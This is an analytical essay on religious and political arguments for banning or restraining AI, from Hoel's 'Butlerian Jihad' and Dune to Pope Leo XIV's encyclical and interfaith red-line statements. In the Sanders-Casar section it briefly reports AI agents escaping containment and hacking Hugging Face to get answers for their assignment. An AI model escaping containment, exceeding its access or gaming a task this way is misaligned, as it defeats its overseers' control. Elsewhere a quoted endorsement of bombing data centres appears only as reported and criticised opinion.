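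Hoel gives several reasons for a ban that concern the machine itself. There are far more ways to assemble a deranged mind than a sound one, so he expects researchers to create "monsters", like the raging prototypes in the film *Ex Machina*, and to kill or rewrite each one until they get it right. Whoever owned the successful version would in effect own slaves. He argues that even a machine that people built and used ethically would be an abomination, because it would have no parents and no evolutionary history, and nobody would have carried it for months or rocked it to sleep. He also thinks its existence would debase human beings. If machines write better poems and essays than people do, novels and films may carry a "human-made" sticker.

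The worry about monsters and slaves is the strongest part of the essay. No scientific theory establishes which systems have experiences, and Hoel asks why engineers should tinker with consciousness more freely than anyone may tinker with the human body. If there is a serious chance that a laboratory is creating and deleting creatures that suffer, its owners ought to answer for that before they list the benefits. But this argument supports only a moratorium, because researchers might one day use a sound theory of consciousness to rule out suffering in a particular design, or find a way to build minds that don't suffer.

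Such discoveries would leave only the charge of abomination, which is hard to defend. An intelligent visitor from another planet would not be a mammal or share our neurology, and few people would call its existence wrong. A child who grows up without love is not an abomination either. Using the word could also do harm, because people are unlikely to be kind to a conscious creature they regard as an abomination. One of Hoel's readers asks how anyone would decide the matter once a machine was conscious and had its own life story, and suggests that by then it might be too late.

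As for debasement, people have kept playing chess and watching human players long after a computer beat the world champion. The comparison is limited because writing matters more than chess to how people understand one another, but it shows that people can value human work even when it isn't the best.

The same reader points out that intelligence and consciousness are separate and that, as far as anyone knows, neither requires the other. Hoel's proposed rule covers both by requiring a developer to show that a system is specialised in some fundamental way, fails certain general tests and is not conscious in the way humans are. He exempts self-driving cars. When Hoel wrote, he could present this as a rule about future machines, but general-purpose chatbots are now ordinary products, and the rule would require their makers to withdraw them.

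Hoel's case for moral axioms, principles that people accept without deriving them from anything else, is also odd because it rests on the failure of rational warnings. A person who adopts a commandment because it will be effective is treating it as a tool and may drop it when a better one comes along. Hoel's defenders have a good answer. Companies and governments will always find a plausible reason for one more exception, and campaigners who must win a fresh argument about probabilities every time will eventually lose one. People who foresee this may sensibly bind themselves to a rule that nobody can reopen. But if the rule forbids too much or too little, they will have given up the means of changing it.

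### The precedent of human-animal hybrids

Hoel's main evidence that modern societies can keep such a rule is their treatment of human-animal hybrids. He writes that the international community agrees these are abominations and refuses to make them, for the sake of human dignity, even though scientists could. He cites no law or treaty, and the actual rules are much looser than he suggests.

A hybrid in the strict sense grows from the egg of one species and the sperm of another, while a chimera contains separate cells from two species. Creating a human-animal hybrid for reproduction has been a crime in Canada since 2004. Britain's Parliament voted in 2008 to let licensed researchers create embryos that mix human and animal material, provided they never implant them and destroy them within 14 days. Japan changed its rules in 2019 so that researchers could put human cells into animal embryos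 and bring the animals to term, in the hope of growing organs for transplant. In 2021 a team of Chinese and American scientists reported that some embryos containing both monkey and human cells had survived in the laboratory for nearly three weeks. Bills to ban such work in the United States failed in Congress during the 2000s.

The refusal to let anyone create and raise a half-human creature does look like a taboo. But regulators have bargained over the related research, including how many days embryos may develop, for what purposes and under what licences, much as the Erewhonians bargained over whether to keep their mangles. The precedent therefore supports a narrow ban that allows supervised research better than it supports the total ban Hoel wants. The taboo is also easy to keep because hardly anyone wants to raise a hybrid, whereas companies expect enormous profits from AI.

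### Borrowing a commandment from a novel

Hoel proposes the line from the Orange Catholic Bible as the first axiom. He says the ban is so deeply embedded in the society of *Dune* that no lone wolves or rogue states pursue AI, but this overlooks the Ixians, who do. He also doesn't mention that people accepted the ban after generations of slaughter. Herbert's taboo was also meant to last for ever, so the Butlerian Jihad is a poor name for a pause that its supporters hope to win through ordinary politics. The name suits Hoel's proposal better because he wants something permanent, but he doesn't propose a war, which listeners who know the novels may reasonably expect from the name.

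The writer Charles McBryde (2026) objects to the slogan for a different reason, arguing that Herbert's revolt "was a war on technocracy, not technology". McBryde's essay, *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, was prompted partly by the firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The commandment comes from the scripture of a state-approved religion, and the Reverend Mother who discusses it with Paul belongs to an order that profits from the feudal hierarchy. In McBryde's view, anyone who ignores that context and lets the sentence "speak for itself" is reading *Dune* as a fundamentalist reads the Bible.

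This is mostly right as an interpretation of Herbert, but it is a weaker objection to Hoel, who says that the novels leave the nature of the enslavement unclear and who can think the sentence true whatever Herbert meant. McBryde's contrast is also too neat, because some tools make domination so much easier that a person who cares only about domination has good reason to ban them. His objection is still a fair warning that a ban on machines would leave other means of domination untouched.

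### Muslim and Christian grounds

In *A Butlerian Hauntology*, Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches at Britain's Open University, opposes AI as a colonising phenomenon directed against "the wretched of the earth", a phrase associated with the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon. He looks for an "Islamicate" response, rooted in Muslim culture as well as belief. He criticises Herbert for conflating jihad with crusade and recasts the machine-breaking of the English Luddites as a model for anticolonial resistance. He ends by exploring what it would mean to enact a Butlerian Jihad today.

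Ali sets out his grounds in more detail in an earlier article, *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024). He suggests that AI may be "colonial in and of itself", where other critics describe it as a tool that colonial powers use. That would make it doubtful that anyone could reform it. From Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member, he borrows the ideas that the sovereign is whoever can suspend the law and that the modern state took over this position from God. Ali thinks AI is moving into the same "God-spot", from which it could watch people, sort them and help to exterminate some of them. As an example of power above the law, he says the United States and China keep blocking the United Nations' attempt to ban autonomous weapons.

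Ali's objection goes deeper than a complaint about biased software, and a reader can accept much of it without sharing his faith. But his evidence mostly concerns who owns AI and what they do with it, which supports strict limits on those owners. To show that AI is colonial by nature, he would have to explain why a system that a formerly colonised people built for its own purposes would also be colonial. China's role in his example also fits awkwardly with his claim that people should think of AI as white supremacy, even though he uses "whiteness" to mean an unspoken standard as well as a racial identity.

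Parker Settecase, a Christian writer on philosophy, has much more modest aims. In *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, Settecase (2024) answers "Well, yeah, we do—or we will soon", but qualifies this with "Kind Of". He separates strong AI, which would be conscious, from weak AI, which is not, and general systems from narrow ones that do a single task. The machines feared in science fiction are usually both strong and general, but Settecase thinks weak, narrow systems are already doing the damage, above all generative AI, which produces text and images. He suggests that people shun generative AI.

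Hoel would allow a specialised, unconscious program and ban a conscious one, so he and Settecase would start with almost opposite targets. Settecase quotes the Reverend Mother's word "counterfeit", which suits a chatbot that passes for a person but has no inner life. He also quotes the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined walking through a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push on one another, with nothing to explain perception. If Leibniz was right, no machine could suffer as Hoel fears, but it could still fool people into thinking that it did.

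A community can start shunning a technology without waiting for legislation, but it may find the habit hard to keep. Settecase notes that the summaries in Google's search results come from generative AI, so even looking something up can break the rule. His categories have also aged, since in 2024 he gave chatbots as an example of narrow AI, and today's chatbots write software, summarise research and draft letters.

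In *Against the Machine* (2025), the English novelist Paul Kingsnorth criticises a centuries-old way of seeing the world that uproots people from place, prayer and the past and offers them consumer goods and technology instead. He sees AI as its latest stage. He told Sayers (2025), in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, that AI's makers are "trying to create God", and compared them to Adam and Eve taking the fruit to become as gods. He cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists.

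On this view, the wrong is the makers' rebellion against God, so safety engineering could not put it right. Of these religious arguments, Kingsnorth's comes nearest to a sacred ban. It is also the hardest to defend to anyone who doesn't share his faith. He calls his sense that something demonic is at work "an intuition" and says he isn't trying to prove anything. Some engineers talk like prophets, which is good evidence about those engineers but doesn't show whether there is a spirit in the machine.

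Kingsnorth argues that AI is an attempt to replace God, but he asks for surprisingly little. He has vowed never to use AI, and in *Writers Against AI* he launched a campaign in early 2026 that asks writers to pledge that they won't use it in their work, won't support writers who do, and will support people whose work is entirely human-made. The campaign has no organisation to join and no law to lobby for. His refusal doesn't depend on machines writing badly, since he expects them to write serious novels soon, perhaps better ones than many human authors write.

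The book also describes two sorts of ascetic, a "cooked" one who sets limits on technology and a more dangerous "raw" one who rejects it outright. Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* traces the two words to the anthropologist James C. Scott's work on Asian hill peoples who escaped the control of states. Mere Orthodoxy's *life with the machines*, another Christian review, jokes that Kingsnorth gives readers a choice between reducing their screen time and bombing a data centre. Kingsnorth told Sayers that he believes in non-violent direct action, and that destroying a technology that would destroy life can be justified if nobody gets hurt. He said that bombing data centres would be "a good idea" if they were developing superhuman AI, but that people would build more unless they learned to see the world differently. By his own account, then, sabotage alone would not stop AI, and private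 vows bind only the people who take them.

James Poulos, writing in The Blaze, answers this kind of talk as a fellow Christian. He argues that for five hundred years the West has fought wars in which each side thought the stakes were high enough to make any means holy. Many people came to hope that technology would free them from that cycle, but now that the technology frightens them, they are turning back to holy war. He wants people to press the "off" button freely, out of love for the humanity God gave them, and to leave the defeat of evil to God.

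Poulos is persuasive about war but much less so about prohibition. A law against building something is coercive without being a crusade, and one person's "off" button does not stop a machine that a company runs somewhere else. His account of jihad is also crude. He treats it as the natural product of a religion of submission, then admits that Christians have their own long record of crusading, which suggests that the doctrine he blames is not the cause. Ali's criticism of Herbert, that he conflated jihad and crusade, also applies to Poulos.

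### A prohibition without a sacred ground

Lawmakers have since proposed, for secular reasons, a ban nearly as sweeping as Hoel's. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

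*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines what is forbidden in two ways. The first definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is very close to the Butlerian ban on a machine in the likeness of a human mind. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", and a new department would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

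The sponsors give secular reasons for their ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they argue that companies are losing control of their systems and that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. McBryde would welcome the second reason. As evidence of lost control, Sanders pointed to a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the incident. Casar said he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" that AI could bring, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

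Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, makes Hoel's coin-toss argument without the rest of his case. Cappelletti reports him saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cerón Uribe's support, and that of other employees at AI companies, counts against Hoel's claim that warnings about risk cannot win people over until the people giving them "get religion". It doesn't refute the claim, because the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and has not become law.

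A secular ban also has trouble drawing lines. The bill also forbids any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. But the sponsors had said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. Reason is a libertarian magazine and was unlikely to support a new federal department, but its argument here relies on the sponsors' own words. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. A religious commandment would be harder to narrow for the sake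 of votes, because believers who offered to do so would be admitting that it was negotiable.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, wants a federal AI agency and says a pause might be needed, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The sponsors' stated reasons leave them open to his objection to permanence. If superintelligence is dangerous because nobody can control it, the case for forbidding it lasts only until somebody can. To justify a permanent ban, the sponsors would have to show that reliable control is impossible, or agree with Hoel that building such a mind is wrong however well it behaves.

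## Churches and clergy who want AI restrained

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter. It is about AI, and within days people were joking that he had declared the Butlerian Jihad. Emma Garland's column in the British magazine Huck, *The Pope has declared holy war on AI*, said the encyclical sounded like "the start of a new Butlerian Jihad". *Why Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical is Compared to the Butlerian Jihad* (2026), in the Belarusian newspaper Nasha Niva, describes many Dune memes, and atheists who offered to return to the Church if it really started burning data centres. Fortune (2026) quotes a viral post that has Leo calling AI "an affront to God and the new Tower of Babel".

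Hardly anyone meant the meme literally, and the Belarusian article says the Vatican has no plans to destroy computers. But the meme nearly reverses Leo's position, and it reaches people who will never read his 42,300-word encyclical. Leo expects people to go on building AI, and most of what he writes about it concerns who controls it and for what purpose.

### What Leo means by disarming AI

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the Industrial Revolution. Leo XIII defended a living wage and workers' right to form associations, but did not call for factories to close.

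His successor takes a similar view. In paragraph 4 he writes that technology is not in itself hostile to humanity and has greatly improved people's lives. In paragraph 9 he says it is not "inherently evil" but in practice is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who design, pay for, regulate and use it. He therefore rejects a simple yes or no to technology and illustrates the real choice with two Bible stories about building. At Babel, people with a single language build a tower to heaven to make a name for themselves and end up scattered and unable to understand one another. In Jerusalem after the exile, Nehemiah gives each family a section of the ruined wall to repair.

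Leo does invoke Babel, as the viral post says, but he uses it to condemn proud and centralised building, and the alternative he offers is also a building project. In paragraph 111, he tells AI developers that innovation can represent "human participation in the divine act of creation". Neither Paul Kingsnorth nor anyone who held to the commandment in *Dune* could tell them that.

In paragraph 106, Leo defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" as responsible care for the human family, since laws and institutions develop more slowly than the technology. This is not a pause in the usual sense, because it concerns adopting AI rather than developing it. A hospital could wait five years before using a new model while laboratories went on training its successors. In paragraph 107, he asks for a politics able to slow things down "when everything is accelerating", which could cover development too, but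 he doesn't specify what politicians should slow or for how long.

In the same paragraph, Leo criticizes AI safety research. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act in accordance with human values, and he asks whose values those are. A more moral AI, he writes, is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few". That is a fair challenge to any company whose chatbot advises hundreds of millions of people. But he assumes that the system does what its makers intend. Many people who worry about AI risk fear that the makers will fail at this, and a public debate about values would not fix that.

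In paragraph 110, Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed", the word that caught most people's attention. He means freeing it from a race in which companies and countries try to dominate one another with ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. He explains that disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity". It also means freeing AI from monopolies and opening it to public argument.

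At the launch, Pope Leo explained his choice of word by comparing disarming AI with nuclear disarmament, for which the Church has long worked. In the address, reproduced in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he adds that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone. The comparison implies eliminating weapons while keeping peaceful uses, and he also told his audience not to fear AI. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes a meeting in Rome that July, where participants drew on the encyclical and issued their own declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

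The comparison makes Leo's intention clear but understates the difficulty. Inspectors can tell a warhead from a reactor, but the same general-purpose AI model can summarise medical records and pick bombing targets. Leo sees part of this problem, warning in paragraph 183 that people can quickly turn defensive technology to attack.

He rejects holy war in paragraph 223: "to fight in the name of religion means attacking religion itself". He also quotes the fantasy writer J.R.R. Tolkien on uprooting evil "in the fields that we know".

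The meme does reflect one real resemblance, because Leo shares both of the Reverend Mother's complaints in *Dune*, that people surrender their judgment and that others exploit this. He worries in paragraph 100 that easy answers weaken people's judgment, and in paragraph 108 that small groups will use AI to steer elections and markets to their own advantage. He agrees with much of Herbert's diagnosis, but he looks to government for a remedy.

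### Weapons, monopolies and the law

Leo's firmest demands concern war. In paragraph 198 he writes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". He wants investigators to be able to reconstruct how any military system reached a decision, so that nobody can blame "the machine", and he wants the people who design, train, authorise and use such systems to answer for what they do. He also asks for international rules to curb the arms race and protect civilians.

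Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, so it might one day kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would. Leo says this couldn't settle the matter, because moral judgment requires conscience and the recognition of another person as a person, which no calculation can supply. His reason would hold however accurate the weapon became, so his rule is a sacred ban in the strict sense, though it forbids only one use of machines rather than the machines themselves.

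Leo also argues that AI makes wars faster and more impersonal, and so easier to start. Evidence could count against this claim, because it is about consequences. If an autonomous weapon spared civilians and didn't make wars more frequent, requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths. Leo doesn't weigh that case. Someone who shares his view of conscience may accept those deaths, but others will want to know how many there would be.

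The position predates his papacy. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls it long held and quotes Pope Francis telling an audience in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

Leo argues that AI strengthens those who already have money, expertise and data. Private companies now have more capacity to act than many governments, he writes, which makes their power harder to direct towards the common good. He wants regulators to stop treating data as purely private property, since many people contribute to it, and he asks for universal access to the technology and the education needed to use it. He also asks for laws that provide independent oversight and clear responsibility at every stage, so that people denied a job or loan by an algorithm can challenge the decision and obtain a remedy.

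Leo wants both wide access to AI and strict control over it, and these aims can conflict. Spreading AI widely weakens monopolies, but it also puts dangerous abilities into more hands. Governments, by contrast, have tried to contain nuclear weapons by limiting the number of states that have them. Leo leaves legislators to decide which aim should give way in a particular case. He would probably say this is their job, because the Church's social teaching offers principles and does not claim to offer technical solutions.

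### An AI company at the launch, and the question of persons

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spoke at the launch. Leo thanked him by name and accepted his invitation "to walk together". The American bishops' conference (USCCB) report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) traces the Vatican's contacts with technology companies back nearly a decade, to private talks called the Minerva Dialogues. Silicon Valley is divided over Leo, and the investor Peter Thiel has attacked him.

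Leo would hardly have given Olah, of Anthropic, a place on the platform if he were declaring war on AI. Anthropic probably gained respectability from the occasion. But Olah used his time to warn of "a real possibility" that AI will displace human workers on a very large scale, and he was in the room when Leo published his criticism of companies that write their own morality into machines.

Olah and Leo seem to disagree about what AI is. According to the Belarusian article, Olah said that researchers keep finding unexplained structures inside their models that resemble those in human brains and simulate states such as fear or pleasure. Leo writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. If he is right, Erik Hoel's worry about suffering machines is unfounded, and the best secular reason for a sacred ban is lost. But Leo asserts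 this without arguing for it at length, and no accepted scientific test could confirm it.

He returned to the subject on 30 October 2026, in a speech to AI researchers at a meeting promoted by the Pontifical Academy for Life. He warned them against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) put the remark in its headline as "machines are instruments, not persons". Legal personhood doesn't require a mind, and companies already have it. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Leo was concerned that legal personhood for AI would obscure human responsibility. If an AI agent could own property and be sued, a developer whose agent emptied someone's bank account might tell the victim to sue the agent.

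This argument doesn't depend on whether AI can feel. The law holds a dog's owner liable if it bites someone and forbids the owner to torture it, without treating the dog as a legal person. Legislators could likewise keep developers liable and protect an AI system from cruelty if they had reason to think it could suffer.

Gary Marcus, who sat a few feet away, reproduces part of the speech in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). Speaking five months after the encyclical, Leo said that people have a responsibility to guide and change AI's applications and, "when necessary, reject" them. He also criticised those who treat AI's development merely as a race. *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a report by the Austrian Catholic agency Kathpress, adds that he wanted international oversight and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Associated Press report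 *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he told the researchers that the "most urgent" task was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice.

### What other religious leaders have signed

The first prominent American appeal came on 21 May 2025, a year before the encyclical, when a group of mainly evangelical Christians wrote to President Donald Trump. The text and signatures are in *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The leading signatories were Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders, Samuel Rodriguez of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God in the United States. People without church office also signed, including one who described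 himself only as "Christian and father".

They asked Trump to set up an advisory council, or assign an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted powerful tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also told him that America must win the AI race and that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down.

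It is hard to see how Trump could do all of this. The companies in the race are trying to build machines smarter than humans, and a country that stops to check whether it can control those machines may fall behind one that doesn't. The signatories said that victory must not come "at any cost", but they did not say what Trump should do if caution meant losing the race.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI, signed it, though his signature does not commit the Vatican. Moore and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also signed. The statement was not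 specifically religious, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the actor Stephen Fry among the other signatories.

The same month, Christian and Jewish leaders meeting in Rome signed a joint statement on AI ethics. Deseret News (2025) dates its release to 22 October, while Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* gives 23 October. Moore and Kim signed again, along with Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Kristine Torjesen of the science and faith organisation BioLogos, Rabbi David Bashevkin and the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman. EPPC (2025), a conservative research centre in Washington, announced that its president, Ryan Anderson, had signed too.

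Most of their statement sets out principles such as accuracy, transparency, privacy and human dignity. They also asked for independent evaluation of AI systems and safeguards for children. They drew a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence until there is agreement that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the broader public. "Above all," they added, "we must refuse to idolize or worship AI".

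Kim later explained his reasons in the Wall Street Journal. *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* argues that Genesis took the image of God, which ancient kings had claimed for themselves, and extended it to everyone, including slaves. He thinks regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". That phrase fits the Rome statement's approach to most AI well, but a rule against developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met is a brake, and Kim has signed two statements calling for one.

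The fourth appeal, on weapons, is a letter that 20 signatories sent on 17 April 2026 to the leaders of the armed services committees in both houses of Congress. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published and promoted it. The signatories observe that Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but leaves this vague, and that the defence secretary can change the policy without asking Congress. They want a law requiring a person to examine each target that an AI system recommends, confirm that striking it complies with the rules of war, and clearly authorise the strike.

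The advocacy group loosely calls them faith leaders. Six are rabbis and one is a Catholic monsignor. The rest include professors, the directors of Latter-day Saint organisations, the leaders of a Buddhist AI project and a technology economist.

| Who and when | What they would forbid | What they would allow | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical letter to Trump, May 2025 | Autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody can control | Rapid development of useful tools; winning the AI race | Christian faith, national leadership and the danger of losing control |
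| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Other AI tools | Risks to freedom, security and human survival; no religious ground |
| Christian and Jewish statement in Rome, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until people agree it is safe, controllable and wanted; worship of AI | AI that remains a tool under human control | God made human beings in his image |
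| Letter to Congress on AI weapons, April 2026 | Strikes on AI-recommended targets without a person's approval | AI-assisted weapons, with possible exceptions for missile defence and emergencies | The sanctity of life, and the limits of today's AI |
| Leo XIV, May 2026 | Leaving lethal or other irreversible decisions to machines | AI as a tool, under law and public oversight | Human dignity, conscience and personal responsibility |

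### How close they come to prohibition

None of these leaders asks for a ban on thinking machines as such. The closest they come is a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. It could last a year or forever, depending on who decides whether the conditions have been met, which neither October statement specifies. Scientists disagree so deeply about AI risk that they might never reach a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, but a company could also find a few hundred who already agree that superintelligence can be built safely. Still, the signatories accept in principle that it could one day be permissible, which Hoel could not accept.

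The letter to Congress calls human ownership of the decision to kill a "simple, sacred principle" and says that nobody may "ever" delegate it. Yet it also suggests exceptions for emergencies and for systems such as missile defence, where delay is dangerous. Missile defence need not break the principle, because it usually destroys other missiles. An exception for emergencies is more serious, since a commander under attack can describe almost any decision to fire as an emergency. Leo's rule in paragraph 200 has no such exceptions. The letter also argues both that machines cannot grasp the gravity of killing, which is a permanent objection, and that "today's AI is not ready", which may stop being true.

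Congress has given the religious leaders part of what they asked for. A Senate committee approved a defence bill on 10 June 2026 that emphasises human judgment, but Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that it also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a separate bill from July that would write human oversight into federal law, and mentions the religious leaders' letter.

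### Muslim, Orthodox, Hindu and Buddhist voices

Western Christians and Jews dominate the lists of signatures, but believers of other faiths have also joined the debate. In July 2024 leaders from eleven world religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, gathered in Hiroshima to support the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that the Vatican launched in 2020. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports 16 new signatories at the event. Under the Rome Call, developers should include everyone, serve the good of humanity and respect the natural world. It has no red line comparable to those religious leaders drew in 2025.

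In November 2024 the Christian Council of Nigeria and the Muslim organisation Jama'atu Nasril Islam agreed in Abuja that religious leaders should help direct the country's use of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* lists this meeting, along with a consultation of 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi in July 2025 and a conference on AI and Indian spirituality at Haridwar that September. It also links to an essay from an Islamic perspective whose author wants individuals and whole communities to remain free to refuse AI. This is an unusually strong form of restraint, because people have little real freedom to refuse AI if every school, bank and clinic requires them to use it.

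Religious groups are also planning formal declarations and studies on AI with grants from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* describes the funded projects. Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa intend to produce a declaration on Islamic principles for AI. A group in India will seek a consensus statement from Hindu and other Indian traditions. Orthodox scholars from the Ecumenical Patriarchate and four national churches will study how AI affects persons, children and the family. A network of about 350 churches from more than 120 countries will draw up red lines for AI.

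### Recruitment or shared concern

The Future of Life Institute has worked hard to bring religion into the AI debate. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, spoke at a Vatican forum in October 2024 and urged the Church to draw a clear line between useful tools and the pursuit of a "digital god". Its staff have since helped hold or fund meetings on three continents. Its grant programme offered up to $1.5 million in total, in awards of $30,000 to $300,000. Applicants had to identify moral red lines of their own choosing, and the institute quoted the evangelical letter as an example. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying.

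A sceptic can make a good case that a secular campaign has recruited the clergy it needed. The Future of Life Institute organised the superintelligence statement. It also launched the evangelical letter at an event where Tegmark and Moore shared a panel, and its representatives passed the letter to journalists, as Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Brian Boyd, the institute's US faith liaison, signed the letter to Congress. Two other signatories lead Faith Matters and Organized Intelligence, Latter-day Saint groups that run a project together. The institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $174,000 for that project.

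The American Security Foundation organised the Rome statement, but the statement sets almost the same conditions for superintelligence as the institute does: safety, control and public support. Two people signed both documents in the same month, so the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, convenes a coalition of clergy called Faith Leaders for Secure AI, which scheduled its first online meeting for 23 June 2026. The coalition offers pastors a handbook with sermon ideas and an eight-week study course, and tells them, "Ezekiel was appointed to his post. So were you." Members need not endorse any policy or even make their names public. The coalition may educate many congregations, but its members do not necessarily support a ban.

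The dates support the case for shared concern, since the Minerva Dialogues and the Rome Call both came years before the institute's programme for religious groups. In 2025, America's Catholic bishops sent Congress their own recommendations, which USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* presents as an application of Catholic teaching on human dignity. Churches also had their own reasons to care about work, war and idols long before chatbots existed.

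The content of the statements also suggests independence, since someone hired by the institute would probably not have told Trump that America "must win" a race the institute wants to stop. Leo is a better test, because the institute's allies asked him directly for a particular rule. In September 2025 Benanti led a Vatican workshop with Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They sent the pope an appeal that included a prohibition on developing superintelligence. When Leo set out his views on governing AI eight months later, he wrote about monopolies, data, exploited workers and accountability, but did not call for that prohibition. Tegmark still praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*.

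AI companies also court the clergy. Anthropic and OpenAI met religious groups in the spring of 2026 at a round table called the Faith-AI Covenant. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that religious leaders helped with the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. Boyd told reporters that such meetings had "some aspect of PR" (Arab Times, 2026). He has a point, though his own employer also benefits when clergy repeat its warnings.

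This evidence suggests that the churches' concern is their own, but that the institute strongly influenced their demand for a red line at superintelligence. Outside help makes the statements less independent of one another than a list of them suggests. Moore signed three of the four American and Roman appeals, and the same few organisations were behind several of them. The statements can still be sincere, and few pastors could follow AI research without some help. When the funded declarations arrive, the presence of red lines will reveal little about what a community believes, because the grant required them. Where each community draws its lines, and whether its members keep to them after the grant runs out, will be better evidence.

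## The claim that restraining AI serves the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, a Protestant who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks that people who demand worldwide limits on AI are preparing the way for the Antichrist, usually without knowing it. Paul Kingsnorth, by contrast, accuses the builders of AI of rebelling against God. Politicians have reason to listen to Thiel because he is a major Republican donor who backed Donald Trump early and financed J.D. Vance's Senate campaign.

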